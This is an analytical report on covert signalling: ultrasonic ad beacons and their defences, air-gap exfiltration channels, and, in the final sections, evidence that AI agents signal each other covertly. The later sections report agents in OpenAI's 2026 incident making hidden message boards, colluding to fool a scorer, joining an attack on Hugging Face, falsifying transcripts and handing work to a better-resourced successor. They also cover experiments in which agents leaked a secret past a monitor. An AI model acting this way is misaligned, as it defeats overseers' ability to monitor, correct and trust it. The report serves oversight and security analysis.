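Mavroudis and colleagues worked on both the sending and receiving sides. For the sending side, they wrote a Chrome extension that inserts a short script into every web page as it loads. The script finds each audio source, such as an embedded video, and routes it through a filter before it reaches the speakers. The filter reduces everything above 18 kHz by 70 decibels, which cuts its amplitude by a factor of more than 3,000, and leaves lower frequencies unchanged. The team tested the extension against real apps containing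 SilverPush's code and reported that it blocked the beacons completely.

The extension blocks ultrasound without first identifying it as a beacon, so it also stops unfamiliar codes, provided they stay above 18 kHz. It blocks legitimate ultrasound too, such as a signal for connecting two devices, unless the user makes an exception for that browser tab. It could not filter sound from some older technologies, notably the Flash player, or from a television, a shop or another program on the same computer. *MOSQUITO* mentions an open-source Chrome filter called SilverDog and suggests placing such a filter in the operating system's audio software to stop malware.

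On the receiving side, Mavroudis and colleagues modified Android to add a separate permission for ultrasound, which it lacked. They then changed the part of Android that passes microphone audio to apps so that it removed high frequencies for any app without the new permission. Without that permission, a voice memo app would work as before, but a tracking app would be unable to detect beacons.

The change took fewer than a hundred lines of code and a few bytes of extra memory, and it worked in real time. It would also have given app stores a warning sign. Very few apps need ultrasound, so a quiz app that requested it would deserve a closer look, even if its developer had disguised the code well.

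But this defence required a change to the operating system, so a phone's owner could not just download it. It also relied on owners to refuse the permission, and Arp and colleagues observed that people tend to grant permissions blindly when they want what an app offers. And it did not help honest developers, whose apps still needed access to all the microphone's audio, including conversations, to pick up a few tones.

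Mavroudis and colleagues proposed a system service to solve this last problem. Companies would agree on a standard format for beacons, and a trusted part of Android would listen for them, decode them and pass only the resulting code to apps. An app that greets visitors to a stadium would not need access to the microphone. Android would remove ultrasound from the recordings it gave to all other apps, so they could not receive beacons in a format a company had invented for itself. Android already handled Bluetooth beacons through a similar central service.

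A shared service would also have had practical benefits. Each ultrasonic app was checking the microphone separately, which drained the battery and locked out other apps. During the team's experiments, Android's camera app crashed several times while another app was listening for beacons.

Mavroudis and colleagues did not build the service, which would have needed the cooperation of companies that all used their own incompatible formats. They acknowledged that even with that cooperation, it would not have stopped an aggressive advertising company from tracking people with standard beacons. It would have protected people's conversations and let investigators see in one place which apps were receiving beacons and how often.

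### The SoniControl firewall

These defences either needed a new version of Android or covered only web pages. In March 2018 a group at St. Pölten University of Applied Sciences in Austria released SoniControl, a defence that Android users could install themselves. *SoniControl app launch !* (Ringot, 2018) announced it as the first ultrasonic firewall in Google's app store. The app listened for ultrasound through the phone's microphone, warned the owner and offered to block the signal.

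Detecting beacons on a phone was harder than detecting them in recordings, as Arp and colleagues had done, because a phone moves between quiet rooms, streets and shops. Zeppelzauer, Ringot and Taurer (2018) point out in *SoniControl* that ordinary sounds often extend into the ultrasonic band, so measuring the energy there is not enough to identify a beacon. Their app compares the sound with what was normal in the same place a few seconds earlier.

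It first removes the audible frequencies and evens out the spectrum, which suppresses noise that covers the whole band and leaves narrow tones standing out. It then stores several seconds of sound, for example ten, and takes the median strength of each frequency over that time. Using the median means that a brief noise barely affects the picture of the background. Finally, the app calculates how far each new slice of sound departs from that background, using a measure called the Kullback–Leibler divergence. In its usual form this is

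$$D(P\,\|\,B)=\sum_f P(f)\,\log\frac{P(f)}{B(f)}$$

where $P(f)$ is the share of the new sound's energy at frequency $f$ and $B(f)$ is the share in the background. If the two match, every fraction is 1, every logarithm is 0 and so is the total. The more the new sound concentrates on frequencies that were quiet before, the larger the result.

Zeppelzauer and colleagues describe a scale from 0 to 1 and set the threshold at 0.5. The formula has no upper limit, so they presumably rescaled its output. The app also checks that a change lasts before raising an alarm, which avoids false alarms from sudden noises.

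In tests on recordings, the detector recognised signals from SilverPush, Lisnr, Google Nearby and Sonarax without needing a separate model of each. The team called the detection robust but gave no detection rate or false positive rate. The design suggests that the app would miss a steady tone that was already playing when it built its picture of the background, because the tone would become part of that picture.

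When the app detects a signal, the owner can allow it or block it. The app stores the time and place on the phone, and can block signals automatically if the owner returns there. To block a signal, the app first tries to take exclusive control of the microphone so that no other app can listen, which does not affect phone calls. If that fails, it plays noise at the frequencies the signal uses. This avoids some of the objections to a permanent jammer, since the owner already carries the phone and it plays noise only when there is a signal to block. The noise doesn't work if the sender is louder than the phone.

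*MOSQUITO* warns that scanning for ultrasound may not work if the scanner is far from the sender. This is a bigger problem for a sensor on an office wall than for SoniControl. SoniControl listens through the same microphone as the app it is meant to stop, so a signal too faint for SoniControl to detect is probably too faint for the app as well.

The SoniControl firewall used up to 15% of the processor on a Samsung Galaxy S5, a considerable load for an app meant to run all day. It also could not scan for ultrasound without access to the microphone, the same permission that made beacon apps suspicious (St. Pölten University of Applied Sciences, user documentation, 2020). Users had to trust one listening app to protect them from the others, although the developers published the source code so that people could inspect it.

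The firewall app had 17,000 downloads when Zeppelzauer and colleagues described it, while some apps containing SilverPush's code had millions. Most people with a beacon listener on their phone had probably never heard of SilverPush or the firewall. Because people had to seek out the firewall, it mainly protected those who already knew about the problem.

St. Pölten University of Applied Sciences' *SoniControl 2.0 Release* describes a later version of the app, which could identify a signal's protocol, turn the signal into something the user could see or hear, and share detections with other users through a server. Sharing helps with the problem that made the television search fail, because with many phones in many places, one is more likely to be near a beacon when it plays. The developers also studied how to bring the app to iPhones.

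The same university designed an ultrasonic protocol, SoniTalk, which resembles the standard that Mavroudis and colleagues had called for. According to the university's *St. Pölten UAS Develops New Method for Near-Field Ultrasound Communication*, users decide which app may send which content. Like any standard, SoniTalk restrains only the companies that adopt it. *SmartAttack* still cited SoniControl as a defence in 2025.

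### Microphone controls in Android and iOS

The makers of phone operating systems could protect all their users at once, and over about eight years they made secret listening much harder. Some of their controls predate the publicity about beacons. Apple launched iOS 7 in September 2013 (Apple, 2013), more than two years before the press covered SilverPush. Apple's *iOS SDK Release Notes for iOS 7 GM* state that the system asks for the user's consent before an app can use audio input on any iOS 7 device. If the user refuses, the app receives silence. iOS 7 also stopped apps that it had woken in the background, for instance to fetch data, from starting an audio session.

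Android introduced a similar request with Android 6 in October 2015. Earlier versions had asked for all permissions at once, when the owner installed the app. Now an app had to ask for the microphone while it was running, so a request from a quiz app might look odd. Arp and colleagues pointed out that an app built for an older version of Android could still use the old procedure, and that people might not question a request from a famous brand such as McDonald's.

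Android 9, released in 2018, restricted background listening, on which SilverPush had depended. According to Android Developers, Google's documentation site, an app running in the background cannot use the microphone, whichever version of Android it was built for, so developers could not avoid the rule by leaving an app out of date. An app could still listen through a "foreground service", a task that continues while the owner does something else but must show a notification. During the preview period, Android Police's *In Android P, notifications for apps running in the background* (2018) reported that these notifications would carry a microphone icon whenever such an app was using the microphone.

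Android 11 narrowed this exception in 2020. If an app starts a foreground service while the app is in the background, that service cannot use the microphone (Android Developers, *Foreground services in Android 11*). An app like History GK, which began listening as soon as the phone started, presumably could no longer do so on Android 11.

Apple and Google then added visible indicators of microphone use. In September 2020, Apple was rolling out iOS 14, which shows an orange dot whenever an app uses the microphone (Fortune, 2020). Before that, iPhones had shown a warning only for apps recording in the background (9to5Mac). In May 2021, Google announced indicators for Android 12, along with switches for turning off the microphone and camera (Android Developers Blog, 2021).

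Google made the Android indicator compulsory for all phone manufacturers. The Android Open Source Project's *Privacy indicators* requires a green sign in the status bar that no app may cover when it launches. Tapping the sign shows which app is using the microphone or has used it in the last 15 seconds. The sign stays on for at least five seconds, even if the app listens only for a moment. An app that checked for beacons every 20 seconds, as SilverPush's did, would keep the sign on at least a quarter of the time.

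Arp and colleagues had recommended something very similar in 2017, a notification and a status display showing when an app was recording. But coverage at the time linked Apple's and Google's changes to concerns other than beacons. How-To Geek linked Android 9's background limit to spyware such as Skygofree, which could switch on a phone's microphone to record conversations. Cult of Mac linked the iOS 14 indicator to rumours that Facebook and other apps were secretly listening to their users.

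These controls do not depend on anyone recognising a beacon, so they work equally well against a new code, a spread signal or an app that records speech. But they do not help the owner tell these apart. As 9to5Mac notes, the iPhone's software has no information about what an app does with the sound it receives. The dot looks the same during a voice message as it would if the messaging app were also checking for beacons, and SoniControl would turn it on too.

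## Air-gap attacks: what laboratories showed and what spies used

The microphone controls in Android and iOS depend on an intact operating system. Research on air-gapped computers deals with a worse case, in which an attacker has already put malicious software (malware) on the isolated machine and needs a way to get the stolen data out. Guri divides such an attack into getting in, collecting data and getting it out, and the laboratory work concerns the last step. His team at Ben-Gurion University in Israel said in a 2018 talk that it assumed the attacker already had a foothold in the isolated network.

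### Signalling by sound

Hanspach and Goetz (2014), in *On Covert Acoustical Mesh Networks in Air*, sent data between ordinary business laptops using only the built-in speakers and microphones. They adapted an acoustic system designed for underwater communication. In the first version of the paper, from November 2013, the signal was slightly below 20 kHz and reached 19.7 metres along a corridor. In the later version, they moved the signal entirely above 20 kHz, where the laptops' audio hardware is weaker, and the range fell to 8.2 metres. The speed was about 20 bits per second in both cases.

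Hanspach and Goetz also placed five laptops around an office and laboratory so that messages could hop from one to the next, at about six seconds per hop. In one demonstration, a laptop recorded what its user typed, others relayed the text, and the last one emailed it to an outside address. Speech in the room did not disturb the signal, but people walking between two laptops did, and the system had to resend. Every laptop was already running the researchers' software, and they said they had not addressed how an attacker would install it.

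The paper came out while security researchers were arguing about whether someone had already done this outside a laboratory. In October 2013 Dragos Ruiu, who organised a well-known hacking contest, wrote that a whine in his sound system was malware, which he called badBIOS, sending ultrasonic messages between his air-gapped computers. According to the news site Dark Reading, the odd behaviour stopped only when the microphone and speakers were removed.

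That would have been good evidence if anyone else had seen it. The Register's *Indestructible, badass rootkit BadBIOS* (2013) reported that Ruiu was a respected expert but had released no data that others could check. One colleague found everything he described plausible, while another raised the possibility of a hoax. A week later, *Researcher skepticism grows over badBIOS malware claims* (l33tdawg, 2013) relayed an Ars Technica report that other researchers still could not reproduce the findings. One of them, Arrigo Triulzi, had examined forensic data from Ruiu and was becoming more sceptical.

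The laptop experiment made Ruiu's story more believable but added no evidence that it was true. Infosecurity Magazine's *Research Shows Air-Gap Hopping Super Trojan BadBIOS Is Possible* pointed out that the experiment showed a way to get data out of an already infected machine and revealed no new malware.

Some secure sites remove speakers from their computers, so researchers looked for other parts that make noise. *Fansmitter* used fans, and Guri also lists hard drives, CD drives, power supplies and inkjet printers. *PIXHELL Attack* (2024) added the screen. Removing microphones does not always help either, because *MOSQUITO* used a second computer's speaker as the receiver. Much of this work comes from a long series of demonstrations by Guri's group.

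One of the group's more recent acoustic studies, *SmartAttack*, used a smartwatch as the receiver, since a watch stays close to the keyboard all day. The attacker must infect both the computer and the watch. The paper reports ranges of more than 6 metres and speeds of up to 50 bits per second, but not reliably together. With a laptop as the sender, 5 bits per second produced no errors at any distance up to 9 metres. At 50 bits per second, one bit in eight was wrong at 6 metres and every bit was wrong at 8 metres, yet there were no errors at 9 metres.

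The paper suggests that reflected sound may explain the recovery, but small samples are at least as likely to explain it. Apart from 0% and 100%, the error rates in the tables are all multiples of one in 24, as if each came from a single 24-bit message. The paper also estimates that the wearer's torso, if it is between the computer and the watch, could weaken the signal by more than 30 decibels, which cuts its amplitude by a factor of over 30.

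### Light, heat and electromagnetic emission

Malware can also signal with light. *xLED* (2017) used the indicator lights on routers, and *VisiSploit* (2016) used screen images too faint for people to notice. Guri reports that a camera with a clear view can read some indicator lights from tens or even hundreds of metres away.

Heat can carry data between computers only at very close range. In a 2015 demonstration called BitWhisper, two computers side by side exchanged data by warming up and measuring the change in temperature.

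Electromagnetic methods use the faint radio waves that cables and circuits give off. *RAMBO* (Guri, 2024) made a computer's memory transmit 1,000 bits per second to a nearby radio receiver, and *SATAn* (2022) used the cable to a hard drive as an antenna. A Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio waves, would stop these signals. To get past the cage, Guri's group used magnetic fields from the processor, which pass through the metal to a nearby sensor.

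Short range and low speed used to limit all of these methods. *VisiSploit* put the range of several electromagnetic ones at about 5 to 10 metres, and *xLED* listed a speed of 480 bits per second for AirHopper, a radio method from 2014. Two recent methods that use video cables have far exceeded those figures. One reached 81.7 metres, according to Hackaday's *Video Cable Becomes Transmitter With TEMPEST-LoRa* (2025). In the other, *TrojPix* (2026), Zhang, Zhang and colleagues imperceptibly changed the pixels on a screen so that the cable carrying them radiated a signal. The team measured its highest speed and longest range separately, according to The Hacker News' *New TrojPix Attack Leaks Data From Air-Gapped Systems via Video Cable Emissions* (2026).

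| Work | Medium | Highest speed | Longest range | Time to send one megabyte at that speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hanspach and Goetz | Sound | About 20 bits per second | 19.7 m | 4.6 days |
| *SmartAttack* | Sound | 50 bits per second | 9 m | 44 hours |
| TEMPEST-LoRa, in Hackaday | Radio | 21,600 bits per second | 81.7 m | 6 minutes |
| TrojPix, by Zhang and colleagues | Radio | 8.1 million bits per second | 208 m | 1 second |

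Sound is still far too slow for stealing documents in bulk, but it can transmit a password or an encryption key in under a minute. Radio is no longer too slow for bulk theft. Attacks in every medium, including TrojPix and SPECTER, still require an infected computer. SPECTER, which *SPECTER Attack Uses USB Power Signals to Leak Data From Air-Gapped PCs* (Ahmed, 2026) reported in October 2026, signals through changes in USB power.

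### What spies used

The security company ESET (2021) compared all 17 publicly known malware toolkits built to cross air gaps. Although some were made 15 years apart, all were designed for espionage and used USB drives to carry data across the gap. ESET found no known or suspected case of anyone using a covert physical signal. The review would have included such a case, because it covered any malware with a covert offline link between an isolated computer and the attacker.

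Most of the toolkits needed an internet-connected computer as well as the isolated one. When someone plugged a USB drive into the connected computer, the malware on it copied itself onto the drive. When that person later used the drive on the isolated computer, the malware ran, collected files and hid them on the drive. It sent the files out the next time someone plugged the drive into the connected computer. About half of the toolkits could only take data out, while the rest could also bring commands in. In a few cases there was no connected computer, and someone on site apparently handled the drive for the attackers.

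Cases reported since then follow the same pattern. ESET's *GoldenJackal APT group, with air-gap-capable tools, targets systems in Europe* (2024) describes a group that attacked isolated computers at a South Asian embassy in Belarus from August 2019. Its malware monitored USB drives on both isolated and internet-connected computers, and used the drives to carry programs to the isolated computers and information back out. Between May 2022 and March 2024, the group used a new toolkit against a government organisation in an EU country. ESET thought it unusual for one group to build two such toolkits in five years, given the effort each takes.

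*APT37 Adds New Capabilities for Air-Gapped Networks* (Park, 2026) describes the newest case, a campaign that the security company Zscaler discovered in December 2025. The attackers, a group backed by the North Korean state, moved commands and stolen data across air gaps on removable drives. One of their programs could record sound from a victim's computer, so they knew how to write software that used a microphone, but they still chose drives to cross the gap.

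As of December 2026, there appears to be no publicly confirmed case of spies using an acoustic channel to cross an air gap. That July, SC Media's *New TrojPix technique uses screen pixels to exfiltrate data from air-gapped computers* (2026) contrasted TrojPix, a laboratory method, with real attacks, which it said often use USB drives.

### Are exotic channels really rare?

Attackers had good reasons to prefer USB drives, which hold gigabytes, carry data in both directions and need no receiver within a few metres. Many isolated sites also have to move data in and out by hand, so their own staff carry the drives. An attacker who already has this route gains little by also infecting a smartwatch, whose reception depends on which way its wearer is facing. Insiders have the even simpler option of copying files themselves. Edward Snowden, whom Guri includes in his survey, reportedly did this with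 portable storage.

This argument holds only while an easier channel is available. After the Agent.btz worm spread through classified US military networks in 2008, the Department of Defense banned flash drives on government computers. Where such a ban works, an attacker can't use a USB drive, and a slow channel such as ultrasound may be better than none. Exotic channels could therefore become more common as defenders close the ordinary ones.

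The record is also biased towards USB toolkits. ESET learns about new malware largely from reports that its products send back, and isolated computers send none, which ESET calls a significant blind spot. It can still catch a toolkit that passes data through a connected computer, but one that sent its data by sound to a visitor's phone might never reach a computer that reports to ESET.

Another objection is that nobody was listening for ultrasound or unusual radio signals at the sites in question. This matters less for toolkits that analysts have obtained, because they can search the code for a routine that signals through the loudspeaker. Researchers found SilverPush's receivers in the same way, after their search of television broadcasts had found nothing.

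But analysts don't always have the whole toolkit. They know three of the 17 only from leaked documents. In the embassy case, ESET never found the program that moved the data out by copying files from the isolated computer onto the USB drive. ESET inferred that it existed, which is reasonable because another program was collecting files from the drive at the other end.

Seventeen toolkits is also a small sample. If one in ten of all such toolkits, known and unknown, used a covert physical signal, a random sample of 17 would still miss all of them about 17% of the time, and this sample was not random. It is out of date too, because several of the toolkits had been active for years before anyone exposed them. ESET first publicly described the 2019 embassy tools in 2024, so a channel that spies started using this year might not come to light until the 2030s.

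There is therefore good evidence that USB drives were the main way across air gaps, and fairly good evidence that covert physical signals were uncommon among toolkits of this kind. The evidence is much too weak to show that nobody used such signals. Intelligence services have certainly exploited stray sound before, as the British did with the Egyptian cipher machine in 1956. That was a side channel, which has the advantage of requiring no malware on the target.

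### Defences, false alarms and priorities

*SmartAttack* recommends physically removing or disabling speakers and microphones, which it claims eliminates acoustic channels. Guri's own work contradicts this claim by showing that fans, power supplies and screens can also transmit data as sound. Removal does stop the easiest kind of acoustic channel, but the computer can then no longer play sound or make calls.

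Where people need audio, a filter is an alternative. Hanspach and Goetz tested one that removed everything above 18 kHz, and it stopped inaudible transmissions from any program that used the computer's standard audio software. Malware with enough control over the machine might bypass it, so they proposed putting the filter in a separate trusted component that all sound must pass through. They also suggested lowering the pitch of suspicious ultrasound so that the user could hear it.

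Banning phones and smartwatches removes the likeliest receivers, but *SmartAttack* warns that staff may try to get round a ban and that enforcing it takes continuous effort. Sites can also shield sensitive equipment or keep it apart from other equipment. Distance works against sound and heat, but TrojPix reaches 208 metres, so moving a computer to the next room would not be enough. Against TrojPix, SC Media lists shielding and fibre-optic video cables, but considers keeping the malware out most important.

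Defenders can also watch the computer for odd behaviour, such as a program that uses the processor in an unusual pattern or transfers data unexpectedly. This one method could catch signals in several media, because something on the machine has to produce them. Guri cautions that malware with high privileges can evade such monitoring.

Guri warns that sensors that scan a room for signals produce many false positives, because other computers and screens also give off radio waves. *SmartAttack* makes the same point about ultrasound, which comes from motion sensors, industrial machinery and some consumer electronics. Neither paper gives a measured false positive rate, but even a sensor that checked once a minute and wrongly flagged only one check in a thousand would raise more than 500 false alarms a year. If real transmissions are as rare as the record suggests, guards might go years without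 a genuine alarm and would probably stop investigating.

ESET advises defenders to block what known malware does before defending against techniques that nobody has seen in a real attack. This is sound advice even if some spies do use ultrasound in secret. All the laboratory channels need malware on the isolated computer, and every toolkit in ESET's review got its malware there on a USB drive. Controlling USB drives therefore makes these channels harder to set up and also blocks the usual route for stolen data. Attackers can still get malware in by tampering with software or hardware before delivery.

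The exotic channels are the second priority, but they still justify some protection where leaking a single password or key would do great harm, because adding an audio filter or removing a loudspeaker costs little by comparison. An operator of AI agents following the same order would first control the emails, files and web requests in which an agent could write out a password in plain text, then look for codes hidden in audio, formatting or timing.

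## Evidence on covert signalling between AI agents

Whether operators need to look for such codes depends on whether agents signal to each other covertly. There are four grades of evidence. The weakest is that agents used an open machine protocol that developers gave them. Stronger evidence comes from tests in which researchers told agents to hide messages, and stronger still from tests that rewarded hiding a message although nobody asked the agents to do it. The strongest would be agents hiding messages in deployment, meaning in real work for an operator or its customers.

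### GibberLink

In a video that spread widely online in February 2025, an AI voice agent phones a hotel to book a room for a wedding, and another answers. They speak English until the caller mentions that it is an AI agent. The hotel's agent then suggests switching to GibberLink, and the two continue in bursts of tones, which ElevenLabs' *What happens when two AI voice assistants have a conversation?* compares to the sound of dial-up modems.

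Boris Starkov and Anton Pidkuiko built GibberLink at a London programming contest run by ElevenLabs, a company that sells voice agents. They thought it wasteful for agents to generate human-like speech for each other, so they had them switch to tones. The tones came from ggwave, an existing open-source program that sends data as sound, and Starkov was clear that he and Pidkuiko had not invented the protocol. According to *Gibberlink*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, an agent had to realise that the other party was an AI, and the other party had to confirm that it wanted to switch. The developers had not told either agent that it would be talking to an AI.

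GibberLink was not a covert channel because the overseers knew about the signal, although it was deliberate and had a receiver. The developers had written the switch, the agents agreed to it in English, and the content of the exchange appeared as text on both screens. Anyone could also decode the messages by playing the video to ggwave's public web page. ElevenLabs' *Gibberlink* notes that people can hear the sound "but the meaning is for machines". By contrast, viewers could not hear a SilverPush beacon, and the company kept the format private.

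ElevenLabs imagines agents talking in their own mode and then sending a short text report to the person in charge. A careless operator could still keep only the report, and then nobody could check what the agents had said to each other. But this would be a failure to keep records, and GibberLink gives no reason to think that agents would exploit it.

### Agents told to hide a message

Motwani, Baranchuk and colleagues (2024), in *Secret Collusion among AI Agents*, set out the problem formally. In secret collusion, agents coordinate against the intentions of the system's designer and use steganography to conceal it. The paper gives a simple account of when this pays. Suppose that an agent's objective is

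$$J = g + h$$

where $g$ is its main goal, such as the value of an investment portfolio, and $h$ covers the conditions attached to it, such as not committing fraud. If colluding raises $g$, and an agent loses $h$ only when someone catches it, then secret collusion scores higher than both honest work and open collusion. The agents need no intention to deceive. Training them towards a badly specified objective could be enough.

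This account assumes that nobody ever catches the hidden version. If an agent gains $b$ from colluding, and a monitor catches the collusion with probability $q$ and imposes a penalty $c$, the agent benefits on average only when $b > qc$. A monitor could therefore remove the incentive without catching every message if the penalty were large enough.

The agents also need a shared code. If they don't already have one and can't discuss it in front of the monitor, each has to guess what the other will guess, like two people who lose each other in a strange city and both head for the main station. In early 2024, Motwani and colleagues called models' steganographic abilities limited but warned that they were advancing rapidly. GPT-4 did much better than its predecessors in tests of the component skills.

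Two years later, *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could devise their own code under supervision. An encoder agent had to communicate a secret number to a decoder agent. A regulator agent read every message and blocked any that seemed to contain numerical content, including number words and arithmetic. After each round, the encoder learned whether its message had got through and whether the decoder had worked out the number, so it could adjust its approach. The team did ten runs of ten rounds each, using OpenAI's small model gpt-4o-mini throughout.

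The decoder never recovered the number. The encoder's clues were either so plain that the regulator blocked them or so vague that the decoder could not interpret them. Huang and colleagues concluded that strict, rule-based monitoring significantly reduces the risk when agents have no prior arrangement.

The experiment is too small, and too easy for the regulator, to support that conclusion. A pair of agents that succeeded in a quarter of runs would still fail ten times in a row about 6% of the time. The decoder had to name one exact number from a practically unlimited range, so feedback that a guess was wrong gave it almost no information. gpt-4o-mini, which dates from 2024, was also far behind the best models when the paper came out.

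The experiment also gave the encoder the goal of smuggling the number past the regulator, and the decoder the goal of extracting it. It therefore measured whether this model could hide a message when told to, not whether it would try to unprompted.

### Agents rewarded for hiding a message

In 2025 Mathew and colleagues addressed the second question. *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations* (2026) summarises their result as showing that steganographic collusion can emerge from misspecified rewards, meaning scores that fail to capture what the designer wanted. But in one version of that work, the agents had help from separate models, which studied batches of labelled results and used them to rewrite the agents' instructions.

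Dineen, Ren and colleagues (2026) removed that help in *Despite Instructions*. In their main experiment, one agent (the sender) works for a security provider and knows which of four network connections is malicious. It must summarise a public report that does not contain this finding, and it has instructions to keep the finding confidential. A second agent (the receiver) works for a customer, reads the summary and chooses one connection to block. The team scores if the receiver blocks the malicious one. Both agents then learn whether they scored, and the sender also sees which connection the receiver chose. The next round begins with a new malicious connection picked at random.

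A monitor reads each summary next to the public report before delivery. It is told to block anything the report does not support and anything that looks like a disclosure or a code. It does not see the agents' earlier rounds. Each sender played ten games of 60 rounds, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol served as receiver and monitor in every game.

| Sender | Receiver's final accuracy | Final messages delivered |
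|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.8% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 96.2% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 21.9% | 94.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 36.9% | 80.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.8% | 10.0% |

Guessing would give 25%. Sonnet's result is lower than that because a rejected message counted as a failure.

With Sol as the sender, the team then repeated the receiver's final decisions with one of three changes. Accuracy fell to near chance when they replaced the summary with a standard reply, and also when they kept the summary but removed the receiver's memory of earlier rounds. When they substituted a summary that the sender had written about a different connection, the receiver chose that connection in all 160 decisions tested. The summary's wording therefore conveyed the finding, but only to a receiver that had learned this sender's habits.

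This meets the behavioural test suggested earlier as a substitute for intent, because the signal changed with the secret and another agent acted on it. It is less clear that Sol meant to leak anything, though this hardly matters to an operator trying to protect the secret. In a simpler version of the experiment, where senders chose from four fixed sentences, a sender with no memory of earlier rounds still kept using the same sentence for one of the secret values. Some of the code may therefore have started as a habit of phrasing that the receiver learned to recognise.

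The channel was also fairly fast for its kind. Choosing among four connections takes 2 bits, and 98.8% accuracy gives about 1.9 bits per message if the receiver's errors are spread evenly across the wrong answers. At that rate, the two agents would need about 270 messages to send a 512-bit encryption key, if they could use the same code for it.

The scoring gave the agents a strong incentive to leak, which their instructions forbade. The public report gave no clue to the malicious connection, so the receiver could beat chance only if the sender revealed something. Few operators would deliberately create such a direct contradiction, but milder conflicts are easy to imagine. Dineen and colleagues give the example of two agents planning a military evacuation, one of which holds classified intelligence that the other is not cleared to see. Both are rewarded for getting people home safely, so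 a leak would help both.

The agents also had 60 rounds with immediate, unambiguous feedback, and the feedback seems to have mattered a great deal. In the simpler version, the team continued Sol's games from the same point with and without feedback, and the pairs that kept receiving it finished about 29 percentage points higher. Agents that work together only once, or never find out whether a joint decision was right, would have much less to learn from.

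The table can't be used to rank the five senders by how willing they were to leak. Sonnet's messages mostly failed the monitor's checks, so its low score is not evidence that it kept the secret. Opus formed a working channel in three of its ten games, which isn't visible in its average. Both Claude models were also writing for a receiver from another company. In the simpler version, Sol could read Sonnet's choices well above chance, but when the two swapped roles, Sonnet made the same guess every time. The comparison between Sol and Luna is more informative because both are OpenAI models of the same generation and they faced the same receiver. It suggests that ability varies a lot between models, and Dineen and colleagues think that some may recently have crossed a threshold.

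The later agents also had six times as many rounds as the agents in the experiment by Huang and colleagues and needed to convey only one of four possibilities, so the difference shouldn't be attributed entirely to better models.

### The message board inside OpenAI

The closest thing to covert signalling outside a purpose-built test happened in OpenAI's research systems in 2026. OpenAI ran its agents in isolated sandboxes but let them fetch software packages from a shared internal store. In its technical report, OpenAI traces the signalling to May 12, when an agent in a training run needed a file it could not reach. The agent reasoned that another agent might have the file and left a note in the store asking for it. The next day, other agents began finding such notes and adding their own. They did not have to break into anything, because OpenAI had given them all shared credentials for the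 store.

An internal team saw an agent using this improvised message board in late May. A security alert led staff to it again on June 27, but they advised that the evaluation then running did not need to stop. The agents' activity overloaded the store on July 4. OpenAI took it offline, tightened access and resumed its cybersecurity evaluations on July 7. A day later, agents had a new board, where they wrote messages in folder names. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on July 19.

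OpenAI let three outside researchers examine the July events. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that roughly 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files over about five days. Many had impossible tasks and worked together to fool the program that scored them. About 700 then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, apparently to find out how the scoring worked. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that when the agent that started the message board ran low on its own computing budget, it handed its work to a successor with more resources.

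The signals were deliberate and had hundreds of receivers. It is harder to establish how much the overseer knew, as it was with Shopkick's users. Some staff had seen the earlier board, but according to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand in early July that it existed or why it mattered. There is no sign that anyone at OpenAI noticed the second board before July 19. Until then it was a covert channel in the broad sense, similar to Lampson's example of a program that writes a file into its owner's directory. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* quotes one agent's reasoning on finding it: "Covert mailbox among agents".

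The messages were heavily abbreviated but readable, so this was not steganography. They stayed secret because nobody was reading the names of folders in a package store. The agents used the simplest channel that worked, as did the spies in ESET's review, who relied on USB drives.

The agents put more effort into disguising their own records. They wrongly believed that the scoring program would check their transcripts for signs of cheating, and some found a way to run one command while the transcript showed another. Wijk and colleagues found small-scale falsification of this sort in roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. A monitor that relies on such transcripts can't assume they are entirely accurate.

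The incident occurred during testing rather than deployment. OpenAI was testing the models' maximum capabilities, so it had switched off safeguards that its products use, and the model responsible for most of the activity was a research prototype that it did not intend to release. The company says that its production guardrails would have flagged the incident as unsafe. It may be right, but it was judging its own product after the event. These agents may also have been unusual, because the prototype had been in training while the earlier board was open and may have learned there that such boards exist and are worth looking for.

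The message count is probably a little low, since Wijk and colleagues say their data missed a small share of the communication, including some on minor boards. They had six days on site and about 1,300 very long transcripts, and they delegated much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable.

### Cases in deployment

As of December 2026, there appears to be no publicly confirmed case of deployed agents covertly signalling to each other. This judgement is based on news coverage, published research, the reports on the OpenAI incident and one system card (the document a developer publishes about a model's testing). Nobody has systematically searched incident databases and other developers' system cards to check this, so someone may already have reported a case.

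In the system card for GPT-6 Astra, a successor to Sol, OpenAI says that it has not seen evidence of steganographic reasoning. A critical commentary, *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, objects that the card's claims that the model cannot do steganography are unjustified. OpenAI's statement that it has not seen evidence is narrower than a claim of inability, and easier to defend. The statement concerns what one model writes while reasoning, and would not cover a code in the messages it sends to another agent.

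Few researchers have looked for covert signalling between AI agents. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, reviewed 116 papers published up to April 2026 and called collusion between agents severely under-studied. The survey's search method excluded most company advisories and reports from security testers, where a case in a deployed system might well appear first.

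A good covert channel would also produce few reports. An operator whose agents signalled as well as the pairs of Sol agents did would see a log full of approved messages and have no obvious reason to investigate. The lack of reported cases is somewhat better evidence against large, crude channels, because OpenAI's staff found the one between their agents within weeks, even though they underestimated it.

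### Hidden reasoning inside one model

On December 2, 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), concludes that many of the properties that let monitors catch misbehaviour are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. The tests concern single models, so they are not evidence of secret communication between agents. Reasoning that stays inside one model has no receiver and is therefore not a covert channel.

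According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems without writing down any working that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the best earlier model managed problems of about 6 minutes. The report also describes recent models as better at leaving specified content out of their written reasoning when told to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

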